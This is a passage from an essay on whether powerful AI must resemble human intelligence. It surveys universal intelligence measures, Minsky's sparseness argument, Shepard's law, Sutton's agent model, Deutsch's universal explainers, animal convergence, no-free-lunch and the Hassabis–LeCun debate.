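Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule giving the probability of each action after any possible history.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
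- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On a test, we expect an intelligent person to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated rule fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but nobody would mark that as correct.

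Suppose there are only two environments. One has complexity 2, so its weight is 1/4, and the other has complexity 5, so its weight is 1/32.

| Agent | Value in the simple environment | Value in the complex environment | Calculation | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9/4 + 0.1/32 | about 0.228 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1/4 + 0.9/32 | about 0.053 |

Agent A scores more than four times as high as agent B, although each does very well in one environment and badly in the other. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, below a crude program that just records which actions have worked well in which situations, because Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess, which is only one fairly complex environment.

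The weights are open to dispute. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and if another language gave the first environment a complexity of 5 and the second 2, agent B would win. Legg and Hutter expect the choice between simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they admit that nobody has found an elegant way to remove this dependence on language. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their appeal to Occam's razor altogether. Turning the formula into a test also isn't straightforward, because a computer can only approach the true score and can never be sure of reaching it. Legg and Veness (2011) set out to reduce this difficulty in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

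The formula represents the agent only as a rule for choosing actions, so the score doesn't depend on how the agent arrives at them. A person and an enormous list of stored responses would get the same score if they acted identically after every possible history. The agent with the highest score, which Hutter named AIXI, would consider every computable environment that fits its experience, weight each one by its simplicity, and work through every possible future before acting. No physical machine could do this, and people don't think this way. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score especially well, because so much of the brain is specialised for our own senses.

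The formula does give some reason to think that certain abilities are useful to almost any agent. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that rewards the agent for alternating between two actions. A program that can't remember its last action does badly there, and a slightly longer memory solves the problem. In another environment, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then get a much larger one sliding down. A program that considers only the next reward has no reason to climb. Memory and foresight are therefore candidates for F, the set of features that every capable being must have, though each could be of any kind.

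Other definitions that aim to cover every species and machine don't agree on what to include. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately and to benefit from the predictions. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) defines it as the ability to take examples of a concept and produce more of them, and treats Legg and Hutter's measure as one facet of this ability. Under Ng's definition, a language model that could no longer learn would still count as intelligent if it kept producing good answers, whereas Legg and Hutter think intelligence is largely a matter of learning quickly. So whether even learning counts as a universal feature depends on which definition we choose.

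### Ideas that any mind would discover

Marvin Minsky (1985) argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* that minds with separate origins would think in similar ways and share some ideas, so we could talk to intelligent aliens if they were willing. He called his arguments "very weak", but they are still among the most concrete for universal features.

One argument is that every mind has limited space, time and materials, so it can't treat each situation as completely new. Minsky pointed out that a scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets of features. A creature that remembered whole scenes would never see the same thing twice, so it would have nothing to learn from. If it divides scenes into objects, it can recognise one of them in a new setting and use what it learned before. For similar reasons, Minsky expected every intelligence to have symbols for causes, which help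 it predict, and for goals, which help it decide how to spend its time.

His other argument, which he called sparseness, is that some ideas have no near neighbours. He and his student Daniel Bobrow once began working through all possible computer programs, starting with the simplest, in a notation Turing had devised. Among the first few thousand, some stopped at once, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one symbol longer. Minsky concluded that any mind that searches through simple processes will find counting long before it finds an alternative.

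He also showed that arithmetic is hard to alter. Suppose someone tries to build a number system without the number 4. Two plus two still has to equal something, so they make it 5. Then 5 has to be even, which means changing 7 and 9 too. Once the system is consistent again, they have only renamed the old numbers.

We find sparseness convincing for arithmetic, and it probably extends to other parts of mathematics. Minsky went much further and listed seven ingredients that he expected intelligent aliens to use, including subgoals, memories, planning and some self-awareness. He had no experiment to support this list, only a guess that its ingredients, like arithmetic, have no simple alternatives. He admitted that sparseness must fail at some point, because complicated things can vary in many ways. He also thought that beings far more advanced than we are might have concerns we couldn't understand,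 which makes his argument harder to apply to AI that outperforms us.

The argument also assumes that a mind develops by trying simple processes first. Evolution may work roughly like that, but a company that trains a huge network on human writing does not. Such a network will pick up our ideas about objects, causes and numbers because the text contains them, whether or not those ideas are universal. Today's language models are therefore poor evidence for Minsky's claim, even when they share our concepts, and they may use those concepts differently than we do.

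### A law of generalisation

Roger Shepard, a psychologist, proposed a universal law about how creatures learn. Suppose a bird eats a red berry and falls ill, then finds a berry that is slightly more orange. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, held that the probability of treating the new item like the old one falls exponentially with the psychological distance between them, which is a measure of how different they seem to that creature:

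probability of generalising = e^(−c × distance)

The constant c sets how fast the probability falls with distance. If the probability halves with each unit, it is 50% at one unit and 25% at two. Shepard thought the law should hold for any species, and even for life on other planets.

He argued that the curve's shape comes from the problem the creature faces, not from anything special about brains. The bird has learned that one berry is harmful. That berry presumably belongs to a larger group of harmful berries, but the bird doesn't know how large. *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (Shepard and Kannappan, 1990) calls this group a "consequential" region. The larger the region, the more a berry can differ from the first and still be harmful. When we average over all the regions that could contain the first berry, we get a curve that drops steeply and then levels off,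 close to an exponential. The theory also predicts that the curve will change as the bird tries more berries and learns where the region ends.

Very different tests have supported the law. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* reports that bees followed it when they generalised about their distance and direction from a landmark. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2024), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, found that people follow it for naturalistic stimuli. But Nosofsky (1988) described experiments in which similarity followed a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve. If both curves reach 50% at one unit of distance, the Gaussian is higher at half a unit (84%, against 71% for the exponential) and much lower at two units (6%, against 25%). A creature that followed the Gaussian would treat nearby stimuli as nearly identical and distant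 ones as hardly related. The evidence therefore supports a common pattern more than a law without exceptions.

Even if Shepard's law has no exceptions, it makes creatures alike only in a limited way, because Shepard measured distance within each creature's own psychological space. A bee sees ultraviolet patterns on petals that we can't, so two flowers that look the same to us may be far apart in a bee's psychological space. Bees and people could follow the same curve and still differ in which flowers they treat as similar. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus argued that a network will generalise as we do only if it shares our sense of which similarities matter, and Shepard's law doesn't provide that sense.

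### The parts of an agent

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning (the study of how agents learn from trial, error and reward), has proposed a common design for agents. In *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (2022), he looked for assumptions that psychology, neuroscience, economics, engineering and AI already share, and kept only what was relevant to most of these fields. He left out vision, language, physical objects and three-dimensional space because an agent might live in a world without them. He also deliberately left out whatever makes people different from other animals.

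A squirrel looking for a nut it has buried illustrates the four parts that remain. Its *perception* turns a stream of sights, smells and recent movements into a summary of the current situation. Its *reactive policy* turns that summary into an immediate action, such as freezing when a shadow passes overhead. Its *value function* quickly estimates how much reward is likely to follow, so a garden full of oak trees seems better than a car park. Its *transition model* predicts what would happen if the squirrel did something else, such as taking a different branch. By combining these predictions with its estimates of value, the squirrel can compare actions without trying them, which Sutton calls planning. A chess program can have the same parts: a description of the board, a fast preference among moves, a score for each position, and the rules that determine which position comes next.

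Some parts of the model have turned up in more than one field. Engineers and mathematicians developed value functions, which estimate future reward, to control machines and plan operations. Neuroscientists later proposed that bursts of dopamine signal the error in such an estimate, the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. Sutton says this theory has explained many puzzling results. If engineers and evolution both arrived at value functions, that is some evidence that agents need them. But reinforcement learning took some of its ideas from the study of animal learning, so the two discoveries were not fully independent.

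Sutton offers the model as a standard to which researchers can compare their own designs, not as a claim that every agent has all four parts. He says that few agents have them all in fully developed form. A defender of universal features has to go further and show that a capable agent needs the parts. Some theorems that we discuss later bear on whether it needs a world model.

In an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, Sutton said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be "almost all the way there" to understanding ourselves, and he called language a "small veneer on the surface". Patel objected that no animal can make semiconductors or go to the moon. We think this objection matters a great deal for transformative AI. Squirrels may share most of our mental machinery, but the part they lack, even if it is small, might be what lets us transform the economy.

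They also disagreed about language models, which Sutton thinks lack real goals. He says they don't have a model of the world, because they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel replied that a language model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but thinks mathematics is a special case because it doesn't require learning how the physical world behaves.

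This leaves two ways to defend Sutton's model as a list of universal features. One is to predict that language models will remain unable to do some important kind of work until they learn from experience. The other is to say that they already have the four parts in an unfamiliar form. The prediction is worth making because it could turn out to be wrong. But if an unfamiliar form always counts, almost any successful system will fit the model, and we will learn very little about a new system by finding that it fits.

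### Universal explainers

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation, thinks that humans and any true AGI would share the ability to create explanations, which he considers much more important than having the same parts. His argument resembles the standard result that, with enough time and memory, a phone can run any program a supercomputer can, because both are universal machines. Deutsch thinks explanation has a similar threshold. People can guess at explanations, criticise them and replace them with better ones, and he sees no limit to what this process could eventually explain. He calls any being that can do this a universal explainer. In his view, two universal explainers may differ in speed and memory, but neither can understand something that the other never could.

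If Deutsch is right, no AGI could be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond a squirrel's. It could think faster and remember more, but we could in principle follow its explanations. Deutsch also thinks it would have a moral status similar to ours. The summary of Deutsch and Siskin's recorded talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* includes the claims that "AGIs are people" and that trying to shackle an AGI's thinking is slavery. The Decoder reports a further reason in *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. Deutsch thinks that human thought is mainly about choosing what to care about, and less about turning a given motive into actions.

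Patel raised an obvious objection on the Dwarkesh Podcast. More than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, and people at that level can't reliably find the expiry date on a driving licence. If some of them could never develop the theory of quantum computing, not every human is a universal explainer. Someone who agrees with Deutsch can answer that these adults lack schooling or interest, and that we don't know what they could learn in a very long life with good teachers. That may be true, but then the claim that all humans are universal explainers predicts little about what anyone will do in an ordinary lifetime. A phone that needs a million years to finish a calculation is no substitute for a supercomputer, even though both are universal computers. An AGI that could explain in a week what would take us a million years would transform the world,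 and for practical purposes its abilities would be beyond ours.

Systems with the same reach can also have different designs. Universal computers can be made of silicon chips or, in principle, gears, and can use very different instructions. Universal explainers could likewise reach their explanations by different routes and might care about very different things. Deutsch derives personhood from the ability to explain partly by treating the choice of motives as part of general intelligence. Someone who thinks a system could produce deep explanations in pursuit of a goal it never chose will reject that step.

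Deutsch's claim is about AGI, not present AI. According to the summary of his talk, he thinks that progress in AI isn't progress in AGI, and that an AI program is in a sense the opposite of an AGI. He could therefore be right about AGI even if a large collection of programs that produce no explanations transforms the economy first. Hassabis and LeCun disagree on a separate question, whether humans have general intelligence at all.

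### What other animals can tell us

All these proposals would be easier to judge if we could look at many capable beings with separate origins. Convergent evolution, in which unrelated lineages arrive at the same solution, offers a rough substitute. *Paleontological Tests* (Lineweaver, 2007) describes some of the many cases collected by the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved flight, and marsupials and placental mammals each produced sabre-toothed predators. Conway Morris takes the number of such cases as a sign that only a limited number of good solutions can evolve, and that intelligence is one of them.

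Crows and apes are the best-known example of convergent evolution in intelligence. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs, and some other members of the crow family move their hidden food if another bird saw them hide it. Chimpanzees strip twigs to fish for termites, and apes in experiments have kept a tool for use many hours later. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 310 million years ago, and by Lineweaver's figures its brain was very small for its body. Birds also lack the layered cortex of mammals. Planning, flexible memory and tool use seem to have developed separately in the two lineages, in brains with different layouts.

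Octopuses are even more distant relatives, since their ancestors separated from ours about 600 million years ago. They can open jars and find their way through mazes, and some carry coconut shells to use as shelter. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms. Octopuses live only a few years, mostly alone, and their parents don't raise them.

Comparisons like these can remove features from F as well as add them. Crows show that an animal can plan and make tools without a layered cortex. Octopuses show that flexible problem-solving doesn't require a long childhood, a social life or a nervous system centred on the head. The features all three groups share are more abstract, and include learning from experience, remembering, and changing their behaviour to suit the situation.

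The astrophysicist Lineweaver thinks that none of this shows a general tendency towards human-like intelligence, by which he means the ability to build a radio telescope. This criterion concerns what a species can achieve rather than how it thinks. He was answering Frank Drake and Carl Sagan, who believed that fossils show brains growing steadily larger and that other planets would probably produce intelligent species too. Sagan thought it was generally "better to be smart than to be stupid". The biologist Ernst Mayr replied that bacteria, fungi and plants have all survived without intelligence, and that among more than 28 major groups of animals, only ours and perhaps the one that includes octopuses developed it.

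Lineweaver compares the apparent trend in brain size to the history of the elephant's nose. If we trace elephants' ancestors back, we find shorter and shorter noses, so evolution seems to have been heading towards trunks. This trend appears only because we started with the animal that has the longest nose. Choosing brain size because ours is unusually large produces a misleading trend in the same way. Lineweaver says relative brain size stayed about the same in most lineages that separated from ours.

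Brains did grow in birds, dolphins and a few other groups after they separated from our lineage, but Lineweaver replies that these groups were less independent than they appear. Animals that evolved eyes "separately" did so over roughly the last 500 million years, after sharing ancestors for about 3.5 billion years. They evolved independently for only about 12% of their history, and they inherited the same light-sensitive proteins and much of the same genetic machinery. Dolphins and humans share an even longer past, including a common ancestor that already had a head and a small brain. Both lineages could change in only a limited set of ways, which could explain why both evolved large brains. Machines, or beings from another planet, would not have inherited any of that genetic machinery.

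We think shared ancestry weakens the evidence from crows more than the evidence from octopuses, but it affects both. The ancestor we share with octopuses probably had neurons and perhaps a simple ability to learn. If all intelligent animals learn from reward, that might be because every capable being must, or because they all inherited this way of learning from that ancestor.

A second problem is that only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence evolves. Even if it appears on only one planet in a billion billion, everyone who wonders about it will be on a planet where it appeared. Our own existence is therefore very weak evidence about how likely it was. The intelligence of crows and octopuses is better evidence, because we could exist without them. But our existence does guarantee that the ancestors we share with them existed. If neurons evolved only through extraordinary luck, observers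 who depend on neurons will still probably find other animals that have them, and may wrongly conclude that intelligence requires them. Forecasters who use evolution to estimate how hard AI will be to build face the same problem.

Lineweaver, though, is mainly asking how often human-like intelligence evolves, whereas the universal-features claim is about what a capable being would be like if one existed. Even if flight had evolved only once, everything that flies would still need lift. So the claim could be true even if he is right that we are a fluke. Still, he removes much of the support that animals might have given the claim, and his radio-telescope test shows how few examples we have. Dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years without building anything. Hannun (2021) writes in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* that anyone reasoning from nature about human-like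 intelligence has "a sample size of one".

A feature can be universal among living things without being necessary for every capable system. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, describe tadpoles with eyes transplanted onto their tails. The eyes connected to the spinal cord and not to the brain, but the tadpoles could still learn from what they saw. Pezzulo and Levin use this and similar cases to argue that biological intelligence is much more varied than most people assume. They also identify five design principles that they think all of it shares, such as building a body from parts that solve problems themselves, and constantly rebuilding abilities as those parts change. They contrast these principles with the way engineers build AI today. Life may depend on all five, but current AI systems can already write software and prove theorems without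 most of them.

### Universal features tend to be abstract

The features we have most reason to consider universal can belong to things that differ from us in almost every other way. A honeybee follows Shepard's law, a squirrel has Sutton's four parts, and a pocket calculator does the arithmetic that Minsky expected aliens to discover.

This happens because, as we noted when we introduced F, a closer likeness is harder to prove universal. A likeness can be closer because it includes more features or because each feature is more specific. For example, we could say that a system learns, that it learns by building models of cause and effect, or that it builds those models out of solid objects and other people's intentions, as children do. Each claim includes the one before. Far more things fit the first description than the third, including bees and spam filters, so we learn less about an AI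 from knowing that it fits the first. Similarly, a defender who moves from "uses subgoals as people do" to "organises its work somehow" has a claim that is nearly impossible to refute but tells us very little about the system.

For Deutsch, the shared feature is the ability to explain anything, which isn't trivial, and no bee or calculator has it. But we don't know of any universal explainer except ourselves, if we are one, so we can't check which of our other features come with that ability.

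Defenders of universal features can reasonably reply that abstract features can have quite specific consequences. The need for lift is abstract, but together with the properties of air it rules out most shapes for a wing. Legg and Hutter consider every environment a computer could describe, but transformative AI will have to work in one world, with solid objects, scarce energy and other agents. Similarly, an agent with limited time and memory may have few good ways to act in this world. Minsky made this kind of argument for objects and subgoals. He was trying to show only that aliens would be enough like us for us to understand each other. That much similarity would matter a good deal if we were dealing with a powerful AI.

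We accept that reply in principle, but the details depend on a system's limits, and machines have different limits from ours. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, so we have to break hard problems into small pieces. A machine that can hold a whole book in its working memory still has to divide very large problems, but it may choose pieces that no person could think about as a unit. People also die with most of what they know, while a machine can copy its knowledge exactly, so it has less need of teaching, and perhaps of language. A defender who predicts a specific human-like feature from a universal requirement has to show that the requirement still leads to the human solution given a machine's memory, speed and ability to copy knowledge.

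## The claim that powerful AI can be unlike human intelligence

If capable beings share only abstract features, powerful AI could differ from us in almost everything else. People who hold the dissimilarity view expect it to. They argue partly from what intelligence is, and partly from the fact that machines don't share the circumstances that shaped human intelligence. Some of them think a general intelligence very unlike ours already exists.

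### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. The more kinds of goals and environments a system can handle, the more general its intelligence. Legg and Hutter turned nearly the same idea into a single score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any such score requires arbitrary choices, because there is no correct list of goals and environments and no correct way to weigh them against each other.

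Suppose a person scores 6 out of 10 at word puzzles and 9 at making sense of a cluttered room, while a machine scores 9 and 4. If the two skills count equally, the person averages 7.5 and the machine 6.5. If puzzles count three times as much, the machine averages more, 7.75 to 6.75. We could stop the ranking from depending on these weights by leaving out vision, but that would ignore a large part of human cognition.

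Language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that these tests don't provide the missing scale, because the scores correlate with broader abilities in humans at most. They also cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who thinks human intelligence consists of separate abilities. Many psychologists would disagree, since people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. But that correlation needn't hold among machines, so the argument about AI doesn't depend on Gardner being right.

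Chilson and Schwitzgebel mainly argue against the common picture in which AI starts out narrow, reaches human level and then becomes superintelligent. The philosopher Susan Schneider had already argued that AI could become superhuman in many ways without ever behaving like an ordinary person. She warned that anyone waiting for human-like AI as a sign of what comes next might be caught off guard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree, and compare the picture to climbing a mountain. They doubt that there is a summit, but even if there were a single one, climbers could pass the three-quarter mark on different paths.

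We find this convincing as an argument against a natural scale of intelligence. But anyone asking about transformative AI has already narrowed the goals and environments to those that matter for changing society, so some weightings are much better than others for that purpose.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence more familiar or more strange depending on how much it thinks like us. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses in most respects, though octopuses, like us, have to find food and mates. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider AI the strangest intelligence we have met because it did not evolve, has no biological needs and gets its goals from its makers.

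An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it acts like us on tasks that need intelligence, which we call likeness in behaviour. It is inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms, which we call likeness in route. The program we imagined earlier, which multiplies numbers exactly and then fakes human mistakes, is outwardly familiar but inwardly strange.

Language models learn from human writing, so their behavior is in some ways much more familiar than an octopus's. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who compared their arrival to that of a space alien able to talk to us "in an eerily human way". The claim that AI is the strangest intelligence of all is therefore more plausible when it refers to how AI works than to how it converses.

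Chilson and Schwitzgebel use adversarial examples to show how a strange intelligence can fail. These are inputs altered so slightly that people don't notice the change, but a machine gets them wrong. A program may label thousands of photographs correctly and then mislabel one that looks unchanged to us. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues concluded in 2015 that such programs had not learned the real concepts and had built only a "Potemkin village".

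Andrew Ilyas and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2019. They altered photographs so that an image classifier would mistake a dog for a cat, for example, and labelled them with the classifier's wrong answers. A new classifier trained on these pictures, which looked mislabelled to people, did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to tell cats from dogs, even though people can't see them. On this evidence, Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe the classifier as responding reasonably, through an alien process. They add that nobody takes optical illusions as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

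This is a good reply to someone who thinks one absurd mistake proves that a system is unintelligent, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel are equally strict with enthusiasts who generalise from one impressive score. But the reply doesn't make the system more reliable. If a bank's cheque reader accepts forged amounts, the bank will lose money no matter how reasonable the alien process behind the error is.

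Strange intelligence might also lack traits that usually accompany intelligence in animals, such as sentience, the capacity for experiences like pain and pleasure. A highly intelligent AI may matter morally, however strange it is, if intelligence matters in itself. But if intelligence matters only because intelligent creatures are usually sentient, we should be much less confident that it does in an AI, because that correlation may not hold for machines. Deutsch would resist separating intelligence from such traits, since he thinks anything that can create explanations is a person.

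### Humans as specialists

The claim that powerful AI can be unlike human intelligence is easier to accept if human intelligence is itself just one specialised kind. Goldfeder and colleagues think people call humans general because an educated adult can do many different things and because a person can choose to specialise in medicine, plumbing or chess. They object that this reasoning is circular, since it defines generality by what humans can do.

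The paper's example is Magnus Carlsen. Many people consider him the best chess player ever, but he would lose to a program that isn't especially hard to write. LeCun, a co-author, explains elsewhere that people lack the memory and speed to explore a large tree of possible moves. On this view, we call Carlsen good at chess only because we compare him with other people.

In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that a human-level system would not be generally intelligent. He imagines a company that unveils an AI which can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number. The company explains that most people can't either, so the system is at human level. Yampolskiy counts an agent as fully general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. People fail that test because they can't learn some things that software can do, such as estimating someone's age from an image of their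 retina or recovering a password from the sound of typing.

Yampolskiy also quotes a thought experiment by LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon scrambled them at birth so that each signal always went to the same wrong place. No information would be lost, but LeCun is sure the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Our visual system relies on neighbouring signals coming from neighbouring parts of the scene, which normally makes learning fast but would make it nearly hopeless with scrambled fibres. Chollet gives a similar example. People are fairly good at finding a short route through a set of points, but they do worse at finding the longest route than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point next.

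Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that AI doesn't need to be general to be powerful, because humans are specialised and still very useful. They prefer strong specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins, and see no reason for such a system to fold laundry as well.

A defender of the task claim could accept all this and reply that our economy consists of tasks people can do, because people built it for themselves. Being unable to see through scrambled nerves doesn't make us worse at our jobs. Human specialisation shows that other kinds of intelligence are possible, and that some would be better than ours at valuable tasks such as predicting protein shapes, but not that they would be good at the rest of our work.

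### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem is about searching. A problem is a function f that gives a value to each of a finite number of points. An algorithm looks at one point at a time, never looks at the same point twice, and can use what it has seen to choose where to look next. For any two such algorithms, a₁ and a₂:

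Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), summed over every possible function f

P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a's first m evaluations produce the values d, in that order. The equation holds for every m and d. So if every possible problem counts equally, all algorithms have the same average performance, as long as we judge performance by the values they find.

If each of three boxes may or may not contain a prize, there are eight possible arrangements. Someone who opens the boxes from left to right finds a prize in the first box in four arrangements, and within the first two boxes in six. The figures are the same for someone who goes from right to left, or who chooses the second box based on what was in the first. Finding a prize in the left box doesn't help with choosing the next one, because the middle and right boxes each have a prize in half of the remaining arrangements.

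The theorem is correct, but most of the problems it averages over have no pattern, so experience doesn't help with them. Now suppose we know that two neighbouring boxes out of the three hold prizes. Only two arrangements are possible, and someone who opens the middle box first always finds a prize, while someone who opens the left box first fails half the time. Our world is more like this second case, because nearby things tend to be alike and the same causes tend to have the same effects. Chollet, in a passage Yampolskiy quotes, says that the tasks relevant to our universe don't fit the theorem's equal weighting. Legg and Hutter's formula also weights problems unequally, favouring simple environments.

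The theorem therefore implies that a learner needs assumptions suited to its problems. These needn't be the assumptions humans make, and they could be as broad as expecting nearby things to be alike, which is useful in nearly every task. Yampolskiy is wrong that an AI could escape the theorem by choosing among many algorithms, because a rule for choosing is also an algorithm. Such a system can do very well, but only because its problems have patterns.

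Goldfeder and colleagues have a better argument, which is about limited resources and doesn't follow from the theorem. A system with a fixed amount of energy or computation will usually do better on one task if it doesn't have to spread those resources over many others. They acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure and hurt when they compete for the same capacity. So a specialist may do better at protein folding, while a generalist may do better at jobs that all involve reading and writing.

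### Hassabis against LeCun

This disagreement became public in December 2025. LeCun said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and that the generality of human intelligence is an illusion. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said a general system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said human brains and large AI models both come close to this ideal. He also found it amazing that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

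In a 2026 paper, Goldfeder and colleagues reply on LeCun's behalf. They define universal intelligence as acting well in every computable environment, and general intelligence, in Hassabis's sense, as being able to adapt to any computable task given enough resources. In their view, humans have neither, because limited memory, time and attention let people handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say this would be true even if brains were roughly equivalent to Turing machines, which they doubt.

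We think Hassabis's argument from Turing machines is weak. A machine that can run any program can't necessarily discover the program it needs. For example, a new laptop could run any learning algorithm, but it learns nothing until someone installs one. Speed also matters, as it did for Deutsch's universal explainers.

Hassabis's point about inventing things is stronger. Goldfeder and colleagues say people adapt well within the range of tasks they evolved for, but people also design airliners, which they didn't evolve to do. Carlsen's losses to computers show that humans aren't the best possible chess players, but Hassabis never claimed they were. We think people are general in a useful sense, because they can learn many things their ancestors never did, though nowhere near everything.

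Neither position implies that powerful AI must be human-like. If LeCun is right, humans are one kind of specialist among many. Hassabis thinks brains and AI models share a very abstract kind of generality, but they could still work in completely different ways.

### Limits that machines don't share

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces many features of human intelligence to three limits.

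| Human limit | What it helps to explain | The situation of machines |
|---|---|---|
| Time: less than a million hours of experience in a lifetime | Learning from few examples | Developers can often supply far more data |
| Computation: one brain of fixed capacity | Breaking problems into subgoals | Developers can add processors |
| Communication: no direct way to copy what is in a brain | Language, teaching and institutions | Developers can copy what one system has learned into another |

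The Rubik's cube illustrates the second limit. Researchers have used computers to find the shortest solution from every starting position, and none takes more than 20 moves. But the solutions have little pattern, so a machine has to look them up in a huge table. The fastest people take about 50 moves, using a method that fits in a short booklet and has subgoals such as finishing one side first. Go experts have similarly found some computer moves alien because they couldn't see what the moves were for. Griffiths explains that the program chose those moves for a small expected advantage much later in the game, not to reach a subgoal.

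He describes this trade-off with rational metareasoning, a theory of how much thinking is worth doing. A thinker should choose the computation c with the highest value of:

(expected utility of the action that looks best after c) − cost(c)

A universal principle of good thinking can make people and machines less alike, because following it can lead them to different methods. Suppose a courier can use a quick rule to pick a route that takes 60 minutes, or compare every possible route and find one that takes 50. If the comparison takes her half an hour, she should use the quick rule, because she will finish in 60 minutes instead of 80. A computer that can compare all the routes in one second should do so. Both choices minimize the total time, including the time spent choosing.

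Griffiths points out that all animals have these limits. This weakens the evidence from crows and octopuses, because the abilities they share with us might be adaptations to these limits rather than requirements for intelligence. His account also predicts that machines should resemble us when they face the same limits. His examples include a space probe that has to explore by itself with little power and a slow link to Earth, scientific fields with little data, and software that has to adapt quickly to a new user. Most machines don't face all three limits at once, because engineers can usually avoid them.

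Engineers can't remove every limit, though. Griffiths says that with enough computation a machine could plan all the way to its final goal. But no computer can examine every possible game of Go, so even the best programs need shortcuts. His argument better supports the claim that machines will use different shortcuts from ours than the claim that they will use none.

### The claim that general intelligence is already here

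In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (a 2026 comment article in *Nature*), Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that current language models are generally intelligent even though they are unlike humans. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made a similar claim in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (*Noema*, 2023). They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was far worse than today's machines but already general-purpose.

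Chen and colleagues start from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Erika Johnson, who summarised the article for the University of California, lists what they don't require. A system needn't be perfect, master every subject, think the way humans do or surpass everyone. They then judge AI as they think we judge other people, by building up evidence from what it does. They describe three levels of evidence:

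- At the Turing-test level, a system can hold an adequate conversation and has basic literacy.
- At the expert level, it wins gold medals in academic olympiads and solves doctoral-level problems in several fields.
- At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They say that leading models have met the first two, and that hardly any humans meet the third. When critics object that the models invent facts, they reply that people have false memories. Critics also object that models need far more data than children, and they reply that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took one year. That reply works for chess but less well for new kinds of work, as we noted when discussing data efficiency.

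The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, objects that behaviour can't be the only test of intelligence. A large enough table of stored answers could in principle pass any typed examination without being intelligent. Maudlin thinks we attribute intelligence to other people because we have good reason to believe they produce their answers roughly as we do. Shoppers can tell real fruit at a glance, but they should look more carefully if they know someone has been making convincing imitations. He therefore thinks it isn't biased to ask more of a computer than of a person.

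In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the claim to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by the role it plays. But many functionalists would agree with Maudlin about the table, because they care about how a system is organised inside as well as what it produces.

In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) adds that only the human mind is a black box, because we know how a language model generates text. Vannacci argues that this mechanism explains the model's behaviour without reference to intelligence. We find this less persuasive. Engineers know how a model calculates each word, but Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says nobody has a detailed account of how the model's abilities emerged. Even a complete account of the mechanism wouldn't rule out intelligence, just as a complete account of neurons wouldn't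 show that people don't think.

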